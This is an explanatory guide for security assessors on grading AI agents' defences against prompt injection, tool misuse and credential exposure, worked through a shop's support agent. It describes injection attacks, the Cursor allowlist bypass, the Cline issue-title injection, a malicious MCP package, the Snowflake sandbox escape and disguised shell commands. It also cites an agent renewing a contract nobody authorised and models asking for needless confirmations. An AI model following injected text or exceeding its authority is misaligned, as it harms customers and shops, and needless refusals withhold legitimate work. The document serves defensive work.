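None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works like CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in designs like CaMeL still rests mostly on fixed benchmarks, as confidence in filters did before adaptive tests. They therefore tested one such design, Progent, which checks every tool call against rules that ordinary code enforces, although a language model writes the rules and can widen them during a task.

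The whole experiment was run three times, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office tasks. The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but with it the agent completed about two-fifths fewer tasks and needed roughly 15 times as many model calls. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one, probably because its disguise also made it less persuasive to the agent. Progent's result may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The office tasks add little to the comparison, since no attack on them succeeded even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues call their results preliminary.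 Their company builds tools of this kind, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports less favourable results for Progent and a CaMeL-style control, both adapted to command-line agents. Neither control clearly reduced attack success across five models, and Progent cut utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with utility figures. The only added defence that measurably improved security was built into the model.

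*INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. One plausible explanation is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools an agent may call restricts very little. The shop's lookup and refund tools are much narrower. An assessor still shouldn't award a high grade just because a supplier uses the name CaMeL or Progent. The protection depends on whether the rules in that deployment distinguish harmful calls from legitimate ones.

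### What the developer and the deployer can each do

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security between developers, deployers, tool providers and users. Developers can train models to resist injection and build classifiers that look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity, which customers usually can't see. Deployers are responsible for the system around the model, and the Forum advises them to limit the agent's access, isolate its environment, check its inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs.

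The Forum's members are AI developers, and this division leaves most of the enforceable controls to their customers. It still reflects what each party can change, since only the provider can alter the model and only the shop can make its lookup tool ignore an address found in an email's text.

An assessor should therefore keep the two kinds of evidence separate. The provider can supply test results for the model, stating the version and the kind of attack tested. The shop has to show how its own agent behaves under attack, with its own prompt, tools and data. It has to do this even if the provider's results are good, because the Forum recommends limits that no text in the model's input can override, rather than relying on detection alone.

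### What an assessor should see at each level

For prompt injection, the control to grade is the rule that outside text may determine the agent's actions only as far as the shop intends. Weaker defences can remain as additional layers at the higher levels.

| Level | State of the defence | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No defence, or only a warning in the prompt | The agent's instructions |
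| 2 | Markings, a filter or a resistant model, or a restrictive design that misses some sources | A list of every source the agent reads and the defence that covers each one |
| 3 | Code outside the model prevents outside text from choosing actions or supplying unchecked arguments, for every source | A trial in which the tester replaces the model's output with whatever an attacker would want, and the program refuses the harmful calls |
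| 4 | Adaptive attacks have also tested it | Number of attempts and successes, model version, what the testers knew, and tasks completed with and without the defence |
| 5 | The shop also repeats the tests after every change and watches the live system | Test dates that match changes to the model, prompt and tools, records of refused calls, and a successful trial of the automatic stop |

The Level 3 trial takes little time because testers don't have to get the model to make the harmful calls. They send the calls directly, as the OWASP AI Exchange recommends, while the program is handling the man's email. They should repeat the trial for delivery notes, stored conversations and the output of outside tools, since a design that covers only emails belongs at Level 2.

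For Level 4, an assessor should ask how the attacks failed. *RAISED* (2026), which describes another training method, reports running an automated attack tool against its models. In most configurations, the tool never received a signal it could learn from, and the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. A supplier could present the same outcome as an attack success rate of zero, so the assessor should ask whether the same tool succeeded against the agent with its defence switched off.

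Buying a filter earns at most Level 2. Until the shop tests the filter on its own emails, it doesn't know how many attacks the filter misses or how many customers it turns away. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a month, 20 of them hostile, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. Even if it caught every attack, it would block about 100 genuine emails a month, five for each attack. The shop can't rely on the supplier's accuracy figure for this, since the supplier may have measured it on a collection of known attacks.

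Like a resistant model, a filter stays at Level 2 even after it has been measured, because nothing stops the attacks it misses. But the measurements give the shop a sound basis for deciding whether Level 2 is enough for this agent. If the shop later adopts a design that meets Level 3, they can also be part of the evidence for Level 4.

### Whether a low success rate is enough

Some companies will object that a Level 3 design is excessive for an agent that can do little harm. If attacks rarely succeed and do little damage when they do, a cheap filter may be a better choice than a design that completes half as many tasks. Willison, however, calls 99% detection "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through.

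The objection is right about the retail group's product-description agent. If an employee reviews its drafts, a successful injection would usually waste only a few minutes of that employee's time, so Level 2 is a reasonable target.

The shop's refunds are less clear. If 200 hostile emails arrive in a year, 5% of them succeed and each success costs at most £50, the shop loses at most £500. But attackers who discover that the trick works will send more. With 10,000 emails at the same success rate, the loss could reach £25,000. A low rate is therefore enough only if something outside the model also limits the total damage, such as a monthly cap on refunds. The rate must also be measured with adaptive attacks, because success rates of 1% or 2% with fixed attacks have risen to more than 95% with adaptive ones.

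The argument fails for home addresses because the shop can absorb an undeserved refund, but it can't take back an address once a violent former partner has read it. No filter has blocked enough adaptive attacks to justify relying on one here, so the shop needs at least Level 3 for the lookup rule.

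## Grading limits on what tools an agent can use

A strict lookup rule protects the former partner's address, but the support agent can also pay refunds and send emails. Each action passes through the tool boundary, the point between the surrounding program receiving the model's request and carrying it out. An assessor grades this boundary by determining what would happen there to a harmful request, regardless of why the model made it.

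### One refund request at the boundary

Suppose a customer's parcel arrives a week late and the model requests a £30 refund on her £45 order. In a well-protected shop, the request goes through six checks:

1. The program looks for the refund tool on the agent's allowlist, the list of tools this agent may call.
2. It checks the arguments. The order number must have the right format, and the amount must be a positive sum in pounds.
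3. A policy engine compares the request with the shop's records. The order must belong to the sender, the amount must be within the limits, and the courier's record must show a late delivery.
4. If the amount is over £40, the engine holds the request until an employee approves it. This one needs no approval.
5. The refund code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. This sandbox lets it contact only the payment provider.
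6. The program adds £30 to the day's total. If a refund would take the total over £1,000, the program refuses it and stops the agent until an employee has found out why.

Step 3 includes the courier check because an agent can use a permitted amount for a purpose nobody approved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers published in August, describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and price may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. A rule can check an action's purpose only if a record shows that purpose. The shop has a courier record for late parcels, but for a broken vase it may have only the customer's word, so an employee should decide.

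The daily total limits what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. That effect would have no upper bound if the only limit were £50 per refund, but the daily total caps it at £1,000. If the agent restarted by itself every midnight, the maximum effect would be £30,000 over a 30-day month.

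### A limit in the prompt and a limit in code

The shop could instead write all these limits into the model's instructions. Jing (2026) tested this approach on three commercial models in a September preprint, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. Jing told each model to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had it judge 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

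That figure overstates how often they disobeyed, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. The models' inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because even at temperature 0, which should minimise randomness, all five runs of a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra took "please execute this" as authorisation, and similar phrases are common in customers' emails.

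A policy engine gives the same answer each time. Let $a$ be the requested refund, $r$ the amount already refunded on the order, $p$ the price the customer paid and $D$ the total refunded that day. The engine allows the refund only if

$$a \leq 50, \qquad r + a \leq p, \qquad D + a \leq 1000$$

Microsoft has published an Agent Control Specification that describes how such an engine can fit into an agent's loop. The program that runs the agent consults it at fixed points, including before a tool call, after the result arrives and before the final output. Three properties of the design matter to an assessor:

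- The engine is stateless, meaning it remembers nothing that could affect later verdicts. The surrounding program has to supply $r$, $p$ and $D$ every time, so the daily limit fails if the program leaves $D$ out or takes it from the agent's own notes. It can also fail if two requests arrive together and the program checks both against the same total.
- It is deterministic, so an assessor needs to try each request only once.
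- It fails closed, so an error leads to a refusal. An assessor can test this by disconnecting the courier's records and requesting a refund.

One possible verdict is "warn", which lets the program go ahead. A supplier could therefore have a rule for every tool and still block nothing, so the assessor should read the verdicts as well as the rules.

#### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP's Agent Control Standard has the same initials as Microsoft's specification but is a separate project. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced on 2 September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation. According to the OWASP project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard is meant to let companies write safety rules once and enforce them at runtime across different agent frameworks.

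The standard does this with hooks, points where the agent's program pauses and consults outside code. According to the launch announcement, which Business Wire carried in May, hooks are triggered when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or starts another agent. The outside code can allow, deny or modify the action. In version 0.1.0 it can also ask about the action or defer it, according to Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to the standard.

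A hook only provides a place to run a check. At the shop, that check could be the three inequalities above or a second language model that an attacker might also fool. Pillar Security uses the term "guardian agent" for the component that makes the decision and leaves its implementation to each vendor. OpenAI separates enforced controls from advisory ones, such as a review by a model, and advises against relying only on advisory checks for effects that must never happen automatically. Supporting the standard is therefore not enough to earn a level, and an assessor has to look at what runs behind each hook.

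### An allowlist that did not hold

Even an enforced list can miss a route. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users choose which commands the agent may run without asking them. Cursor's advisory for CVE-2026-22708 (2026) describes how an attacker could get around that list in versions before 2.3:

1. The user allows a trusted command, such as the version-control program Git, to run automatically.
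2. A prompt injection gets the agent to set an environment variable, a setting that other programs read. It uses a command built into the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Cursor ran some of these built-in commands without approval even when they were not on the list.
3. The agent runs the trusted command, whose behaviour now depends on the attacker's setting. Git, for example, can pass long output to whatever program a variable called PAGER names.

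Both commands look harmless on their own, and the one that does the damage is on the user's list. Cursor could close this gap by covering the built-in commands, but a shell has many ways to perform the same action. Jing tried fifteen types of disguise, including old-style short file names, unusual slashes and Python code that does the same thing as a blocked command. A gate that compared commands with forbidden patterns still let 43.6% of these attacks through.

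An attacker can do much less with the shop's refund tool. It accepts an order number and an amount, and neither can hide a command if the program checks its format. Jing's gate also worked better when it accepted only structured requests of this kind. In that test, 22.2% of attacks succeeded, though there were only 18 attacks.

### Separating the one who proposes from the one who approves

In accounting, separation of duties means that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive payment. Jing applies the rule to an agent that can run commands and change files. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate made of ordinary code allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor has the necessary privileges but runs only approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the records. At the shop, the model would propose the refund, the policy engine would allow, refuse or escalate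 it, a separate payment program would issue it if approved, and a bookkeeper would review the log.

An approval in this design works only once, and only for the exact bytes that the gate checked. Jing added both conditions after tests showed they were needed. In an earlier version, an attacker could get approval for a harmless file, change its contents and have the executor run it. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Having the executor check the bytes again raised the share of blocked attacks on approvals from 61.3% to 90.3%. The shop needs the same protection, because an approval for a £45 refund should not also work for a £450 refund or a second £45 refund.

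Jing's benchmark has 313 cases. The table gives the results for 117 disguised attacks and 54 harmless tasks.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches text patterns | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Much of the improvement in the last row comes from the operating system's sandbox, the only thing added at that step. A supplier who reported only the final figure could wrongly attribute that improvement to its policy gate. An assessor should therefore ask for results with each layer switched on and off.

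The sandbox also caused the loss of usefulness. It blocked six of the 54 harmless tasks, mostly because the gate allowed actions in places where the sandbox did not permit writing. The gate itself refused none. Better coordination between the two might recover some of those tasks. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push staff towards less governed tools, so blocking one in nine harmless tasks could create a new risk.

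The 7.7% rate should be treated with caution because Jing calculated it from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The model had predicted none of these five, so the similarity between the two rates is little evidence that the model is accurate. One of the five deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the file was on a different drive. The final version also had a false-allow rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the benchmark's 74 openly dangerous operations, again with requests for approval counted as permission.

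Jing got stronger evidence by running 88 attacks both with and without the real sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 attacks that ran without it, and no attack worked only with the sandbox on. All of this evidence comes from one researcher and one Windows computer. It supports putting a sandbox behind the policy gate, but the percentages may not apply to the retail group's coding agent, and are even less likely to apply to a support agent without shell access.

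### A tool that changed after approval

The checks so far assume that an approved tool works as described. The package postmark-mcp lets agents send email through the Postmark mail service. Koi Security (2025), in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild*, reported that the package's first fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, from September 2025, added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark said it had not published the package.

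If the shop had used postmark-mcp for replies, the new version would have passed most of the shop's checks. The tool was on the allowlist, and the model's request had the right customer as its recipient. A hook before the call would have checked only that request, since the package added the second recipient afterwards. A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would not have helped, because the copy also went through Postmark.

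OpenAI recommends giving each tool an owner and blocking new actions until the owner has reviewed them, because an update may give a read-only tool write access. This would catch a new function or a changed description, but postmark-mcp became harmful without either. The shop would have been safer if it had pinned the exact version it reviewed, so that updates could not install automatically. Jing's approvals follow the same principle when they apply only to particular bytes.

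Pinning can delay security fixes, so the owner has to review updates promptly. A company that had pinned a vulnerable version of mcp-remote would have kept the flaw until somebody approved the fix. OpenAI also advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a mail service could reject any message with more than one recipient, if it supports such a rule.

### Safe permissions that combine badly

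Reviewing tools one at a time can also miss dangers that arise only when an agent has several of them. The best-known example is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

Suppose the retail group has a staff assistant that can look up salaries. If only the payroll team can write to it and it has no other tools, outsiders can't send it instructions. A different assistant that browses the web but has no private data has little to leak. If a manager gives the salary assistant web access, that one tool completes the trifecta, because a web page can contain hidden instructions and the agent can send salaries out by opening a web address that includes them. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools for this reason. It also warns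 that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

*Agents Rule of Two* (Meta, 2025) turns the idea into a limit. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable means of validation. The rule covers more than Willison's trifecta because its third property includes changes as well as external communication.

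Applied to the shop, the count looks like this:

| Part of the support agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive system or data | Changes or messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Yes | Yes, if emails contain personal details | No |
| Order lookup | Yes, customers write the delivery notes | Yes | No |
| Refund tool | No | Yes, the payment system | Yes |
| Reply tool | No | No | Yes |

The agent has all three properties, although no single row does. It still has all three after the shop narrows the database key, because it can still read private records and pay out money. The shop may therefore keep the agent running only if its checks on lookups, refunds and replies count as reliable validation. An assessor has to test those checks, because counting properties doesn't show whether they are reliable.

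The shop could also split the work into two sessions. The first would read the email and choose a category from a fixed list, and the second would start fresh with only the category and the verified sender. This works as long as no free text passes between them, because a summary written by the first session can carry the attacker's instructions into the second.

Willison objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. For example, an agent that reads product reviews and edits the shop's public website can publish a scam that somebody planted in a review, even if it has no access to private data. Meta had labelled the pairs "safe" in its diagram and later changed the label to "lower risk". One can defend the rule by counting the website as a sensitive system, but then two assessors may reach different totals for the same agent. The rule works best as a quick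 way to find agents that need closer examination, and having only two properties should not raise an agent's grade.

### When a person has to approve

Human approval is one way to satisfy Meta's rule, but it protects the shop only if the employee would notice a bad request. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewing every action "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends pausing the agent only for decisions that human judgement can change.

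The shop should let the policy engine make those decisions, because models ask for confirmation too often. In Jing's prompt-only test, Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of calls about harmless operations, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. If the support agent sent the engine 200 harmless requests a day and asked an employee about them at those rates, the employee would get 56 or about 125 needless questions a day.

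A fixed threshold reduces the number of requests employees must review, but attackers can learn it. If refunds over £40 need approval, attackers will ask for £39, so a cap on the daily total has to limit the damage. An employee who sees only "the agent requests a refund" may approve it without checking, and an explanation written by the model may contain the attacker's own argument. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The shop's program could use its records to show that £45 would go to the card that paid for the order, and that the courier reported the parcel arrived on time.

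The shop also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Jing's system refuses them after a fixed time. AWS recommends sending requests to another reviewer when the usual one is unavailable, and logging who decided and when.

The warning about rubber-stamping is guidance, not a measured result. Jing's tests don't measure it either, because they leave out interactive approval, which Jing calls an unmeasured attack surface. The shop can test its own reviewers by mixing in dummy requests with a visible fault, such as a refund for a parcel that arrived early. If employees approve 15 of 20 dummy requests, the assessor should give little credit for human approval, even if the log records a name and time for every decision.

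### Evidence for each level

An assessor can cite requirements from OWASP's AISVS 1.0. The central one is v1.0-C9.5.3, which Jing summarizes as requiring application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access-control decisions. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary by Beard, a consultant at the security firm LRQA, lists related requirements in chapter 9 on agents and chapter 10 on MCP. The table assigns these requirements to levels of the illustrative scale, but OWASP does not arrange them this way.

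| Level | State of the tool limits | Evidence to look for | AISVS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can use every connected tool, or only the prompt restricts it | The agent's instructions and a list of its tools | Fails C9.5.3 |
| 2 | Code checks some tools, arguments or routes but misses others | For each tool, the checks that apply and any way around them | Meets C9.5.3 for some actions only |
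| 3 | Code outside the model checks every call, and sandboxes contain the tools | Refusals of forged calls with an unlisted tool, another customer's order and an excessive amount; a refusal when a record is unavailable; tool versions that match the approved ones | C9.5.3 for every action; chapter 9 on tool isolation, runtime authorisation and human approval; chapter 10 on allow-listed MCP servers and permissions for each tool |
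| 4 | Adaptive attackers have also tested the limits | Attempts and successes with each layer on and off, harmless requests refused, reviewers' results on dummy requests | The same requirements, with test results |
| 5 | The shop also retests after every change, watches the live system and stops the agent when it breaches a limit | Test dates that match tool updates, and a drill in which the agent exceeds its refund total | Chapter 9 on execution budgets, circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs) and kill switches |

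The forged calls used to test for Level 3 should include combinations of calls and indirect routes to the same result. If the support agent can also issue store credit through a second tool that ignores the £50 limit, its refund rule stays at Level 2, no matter how carefully the shop has protected the refund tool.

Level 3 will be harder to reach for the group's coding agent. An allowlist of shell commands puts it at Level 2, because Cursor's flaw and Jing's disguised commands show how easily a forbidden action can get past such a list. To reach Level 3, the group would need a sandbox that blocks the forbidden effect whichever command the agent uses. The assessor should test this by trying deletions on every drive.

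## Grading how credentials are kept from the agent

An attacker who steals the shop's payment key can issue refunds from his own computer, where the shop's allowlist, refund limit and daily total don't apply. Keeping keys secret is only part of the protection, though. A single "access control" score merges three questions that an assessor should answer separately:

- Can the model read the secret?
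- What does the secret open?
- On whose behalf does the program use it?

Even if the shop keeps its database key in an excellent vault, the man could still get his former partner's address, because the agent can look it up for him without showing him the key.

### The confused deputy

The support agent is a confused deputy because it is allowed to read every order, while the customer whose email directs it is allowed to read only his own. If he gets the agent to look up another customer's order, the database receives a valid key and a well-formed query, but nothing that shows the request came from him.

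Checking that an agent's key is genuine doesn't stop the agent from doing harm with it. Ian Molloy of IBM warns that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful" in *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026), an announcement from CoSAI, an open industry project on AI security. An agent may also have excess authority left over from an earlier job. In an example from Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, a customer-support agent reuses an administrator's token from a previous workflow and accesses restricted personnel data.

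The remedy is the rule that David C passed on: while the model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. If $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the set of records the agent's role may open and $P_{\text{customer}}$ the set this customer may see, the credential should open only the records in both:

$$P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{customer}}$$

A reply to several people needs a stricter rule than a reply to one, because it should contain only what every recipient may see. If a customer copies a neighbour into her email and the agent replies to both, it should leave out anything the neighbour may not see. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization* describes agents that act for multiple users with no way to enforce this limit on what they send out.

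### Four arrangements for the support agent

The shop could give its agent access to the order database in four ways. The last column assumes that the man's injection fools the model completely.

| Arrangement | Can the model read the secret? | What does it open? | For whom does it work? | What the man gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared administrator key in the prompt or environment | Yes, in some cases only through a shell | The whole database | Anyone who holds the key or directs the agent | Her address, and perhaps the key |
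| The same key, held by a proxy | No | The whole database | Anyone who directs the agent | Her address |
| The agent's own limited account | No, if a proxy holds the credential | All orders, but no other data | Anyone who directs the agent | Her address |
| A short-lived token for the current customer | No, if the program holds the token | That customer's orders | The verified customer | Nothing about her |

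#### A shared key within the agent's reach

A developer can paste the administrator's password into the agent's instructions, where the model can read it. Storing it in an environment variable keeps it out of the instructions, but an agent with a shell can print the variable. Assessors should expect to find secrets in environment variables, because the Model Context Protocol specification directs servers that run over a local connection to take their credentials from the environment.

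An attacker can also misuse a stored secret without printing it. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes how researchers hid instructions in a code repository and got an agent from Snowflake, a cloud database company, to run a malicious program outside its sandbox. The program could use cached Snowflake login tokens to copy data out and delete tables. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

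#### The same key behind a proxy

A proxy is a program between the agent and the database that adds the key to each request. This improves security because the model can't reveal a key it never receives. A thief with a copy of the key could query the database from anywhere until the shop revoked it, whereas an attacker who has to work through the agent loses access as soon as the shop stops the agent.

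But this proxy adds the key to every request the agent makes. When the injected agent looks up the former partner's order, the proxy attaches the administrator key and the database returns her address. By sending enough emails, the man could read every record. A supplier that says it keeps its keys in a vault has answered only the first of the three questions.

A better proxy could also add the verified sender's identity to every query and return only that person's orders. It would protect a customer about as well as a customer token would, provided the proxy's code had no mistakes.

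#### An account of the agent's own

With an agent identity, the support agent has its own account, which can read orders but can't open payroll or delete tables. The shop can disable it without locking out an employee, and the logs show which program acted. By contrast, CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* describes a server-management agent that uses a person's credentials to make unauthorised changes, which the logs attribute to that person.

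Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* shows how a provider can protect such an account. Each agent gets a 24-hour certificate, and its tokens are tied to that certificate, so a stolen token doesn't work outside the environment where the agent runs. A separate boundary limits what the agent can reach, whatever other permissions it has.

None of these measures protects the former partner. The support agent serves every customer, so its account needs access to every customer's orders. An agent hijacked by prompt injection also makes its requests from inside the environment where its credentials work.

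#### A token for one customer

The fourth arrangement issues a new credential for each email:

1. The mail system verifies the sender and passes that identity to the agent's program.
2. The program obtains a token for this agent, this customer and order lookups only. It expires after ten minutes.
3. The model reads the email, follows the injected instruction and requests the former partner's order.
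4. The program attaches the token. The database takes the customer's identity from the token, ignores the one in the model's request, and returns nothing.
5. The program discards the token once the agent has replied.

The injection succeeds in step 3, but the attack still fails in step 4. However, the model must have no influence over step 2. If it could choose which customer the token is for, the man could make the attack work by adding a sentence to his email. The program should also start each email with an empty memory, so that no address remains from an earlier conversation.

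### Verifying the customer

The token protects the customer only if the shop correctly identifies who wrote the email. An attacker could forge the sender address. A former partner who knows her email password could also write from her real mailbox. The shop would then issue a token for her orders and send her postal address to an inbox he can read.

Sensitive lookups therefore need stronger proof than an email. Auth0, which sells login software, suggests step-up authentication, where the system requires a fresh multi-factor login or a person's consent before it issues a token for a high-risk action. The shop could accept an email as proof for a delivery status but ask the customer to log in before the agent can see an address. A login would also help customers who write from someone else's mailbox, because a sender check alone would turn them away.

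The shop could also leave home addresses out of the lookup, since a customer asking about a late parcel usually knows their own address.

### Delegation between agents

Suppose the retail group moves refunds to a second agent, and the support agent messages it to request a £40 refund on an order. If the refunds agent acts on that message with its own account, which can refund any order, it becomes a confused deputy for the support agent. The narrow token that protected the lookup does not limit which orders the refunds agent can refund.

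The refunds agent needs proof of what the customer and the shop authorised. CoSAI is developing an open standard, the Open Delegation & Identity Standard, that connects the person or organisation an agent represents, the authority it has received and the specific running copy that takes the action. For this refund, the proof would name the customer, the one order with its £40 limit, and the running copy of the support agent. If $T_0$ is the authority that the program gives the first agent for this customer, each later agent should receive the same authority or less:

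$$T_n \subseteq T_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq T_0$$

An agent's identity can be hard to define. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, points out that two agents built on the same model may behave fundamentally differently if their contexts differ. Current systems have no standard way to represent that difference, so an attacker can reuse a trusted agent's identity in an untrusted context. On Google Cloud, a replacement agent with the same name, code and configuration gets a new identity and has no access until someone grants it. The deleted agent's permissions stay in the company's policies as inactive entries until someone removes them by hand.

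A token also needs an audience, meaning the one service that should accept it. Otherwise, a malicious tool supplier could take a token the shop sent it and present it to the payment provider. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* requires servers to reject tokens issued for other services, and according to Beard, AISVS 1.0's requirements for MCP include validating the token on every request. But authorisation is optional in MCP, so an assessor first has to check that the server uses it. Even with the right audience, a token can give access to every customer's orders.

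### Expiry, rotation and revocation

An expiring token stops working at a set time. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one, and revocation cancels a credential before it expires. A company that rotates a key without revoking the old one has two working keys, and nobody is monitoring the old one.

OWASP's rotation requirement, v1.0-C9.4.3, is only that credentials be rotated on a defined schedule. This is still better than what the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* calls the traditional approach, in which companies use a credential indefinitely and rotate it only after a breach. The checklist recommends automatic refreshing to keep credentials out of code, logs and the model's replies. Refreshing limits how long a leaked credential works, but only the way the system is arranged keeps the model from reading credentials.

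### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. In February 2026, an outsider published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool with a stolen credential. Two detailed accounts exist: Adnan Khan, the researcher who had reported the underlying weakness, gives his in *Clinejection* (2026), and the company gives its own in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). In general terms, the weakness worked like this:

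1. In December 2025, Cline set up an automated job on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Whenever anyone opened an issue, which is a public bug report, a Claude model analysed it and could run shell commands.
2. The issue's title went straight into the model's prompt, so a stranger could get the model to run a program.
3. The job couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The stranger's program could plant files there.
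4. The nightly job loaded the planted files while it had access to Cline's publishing credentials, which the files could then copy out.

Khan reported this on 1 January, but Cline acted only after he went public on 9 February. It removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line tool. The management page they checked showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous sender told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. When Khan passed this on, Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

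On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0, which installed a second program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code or theft of user data. The version was available for about eight hours.

Neither account proves that the thief got in through an issue. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have done it. Khan found signs of a poisoned cache from 31 January to 3 February but considered the entry point unclear. A separate analysis, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, attributes the theft "with HIGH confidence" to someone who found Khan's public test code and used issue titles to obtain the credentials on 27 January.

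The danger came from another program, which had stronger credentials than the agent's job and loaded files the agent could write. An assessor who looked only at the agent might still have graded it well on secrecy, because the publishing credentials were never in the model's input and the job's GitHub token could only read code and write to issues. For any agent, an assessor should therefore list the places it can write to and find out which programs read from them.

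The credentials for Cline's nightly test versions could also publish official releases, so their danger was easy to underestimate. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and on npm both kinds of release shared one package. Rizwan calls a model that has a shell and reads strangers' text in such a job "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

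The dates show what rotation can and can't achieve. If the separate analysis is right, the thief waited $d = 20.3$ days before using the token. If Cline had replaced its tokens every $L$ days, and the theft fell at a random point in that cycle, the chance that the stolen token had stopped working in time would have been

$$\min\left(1, \frac{d}{L}\right)$$

The chance that the token would have expired before the thief used it is 68% with rotation every 30 days and 23% with rotation every 90 days. A token that lasted a day would certainly have expired. These figures overstate the protection, because a thief who knew the schedule would have acted sooner. They also assume that each rotation disables the old token, which is the step Cline got wrong.

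Cline no longer uses long-lived npm tokens. After revoking a credential, staff now test it to confirm it no longer works, instead of relying on a management page. Short-lived tokens alone wouldn't have fixed the vulnerability, because planted code could still have published while the nightly job was running. Removing the shared cache from the publishing jobs was at least as important.

Khan also noted that Cline advertised SOC 2 compliance while his reports to its security address went unanswered. An assessor who asks about revocation should also ask who reads the reports sent to the security address.

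### Guidance on agent identity

NIST has not yet written requirements that an assessor could use for agent credentials. Its February 2026 draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for 10 November on the next steps.

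In a post on those responses, NIST argues that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. Resilient Cyber partly agrees in *Identity Is the Agentic AI Problem*, saying that agents inherit old risks such as long-lived credentials and excessive privileges, but also add delegation over several steps and behaviour that varies between runs. The Cline case supports both views, since a new attack route led to a publishing token that would have been dangerous even without an agent.

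The Cloud Security Alliance has a five-stage scale for agent identity, based on what a company could find out during an incident. At Stage 2 the company knows which credentials exist, at Stage 3 who owns them and what they could reach, and at Stage 4 whether an action was within the agent's permissions. Stage 4 also requires least privilege and time-limited access for each identity. If the shop limited the agent's access only by its role, it could reach Stage 4 with an account that can read every order. When it investigated the leak, it would find that the agent had permission to read the former partner's order.

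Even a perfectly limited token wouldn't stop an agent from giving an attacker an undeserved £40 refund on the attacker's own order, so the Alliance goes too far when it claims that every agent security problem is one of identity and authorisation.

### Evidence for each level

The table applies the illustrative scale to the rule that no text the agent reads can reveal a credential or make one work for anyone except the verified customer. A design that answers only one or two of the three questions well stays at Level 2.

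| Level | State of the credentials | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model can read a broad key, or only the prompt tells it to protect the key | The agent's instructions, environment variables and stored conversations |
| 2 | A proxy hides a broad key, or the agent has its own account that opens all orders, or one tool still uses the old key | A list of every credential, with what it opens, who owns it and which tools use it |
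| 3 | Every tool uses a token for the verified customer, which the model can neither read nor choose | Refusals when a tester uses one customer's token for another's order, and when the token has expired, has been revoked or belongs to another service |
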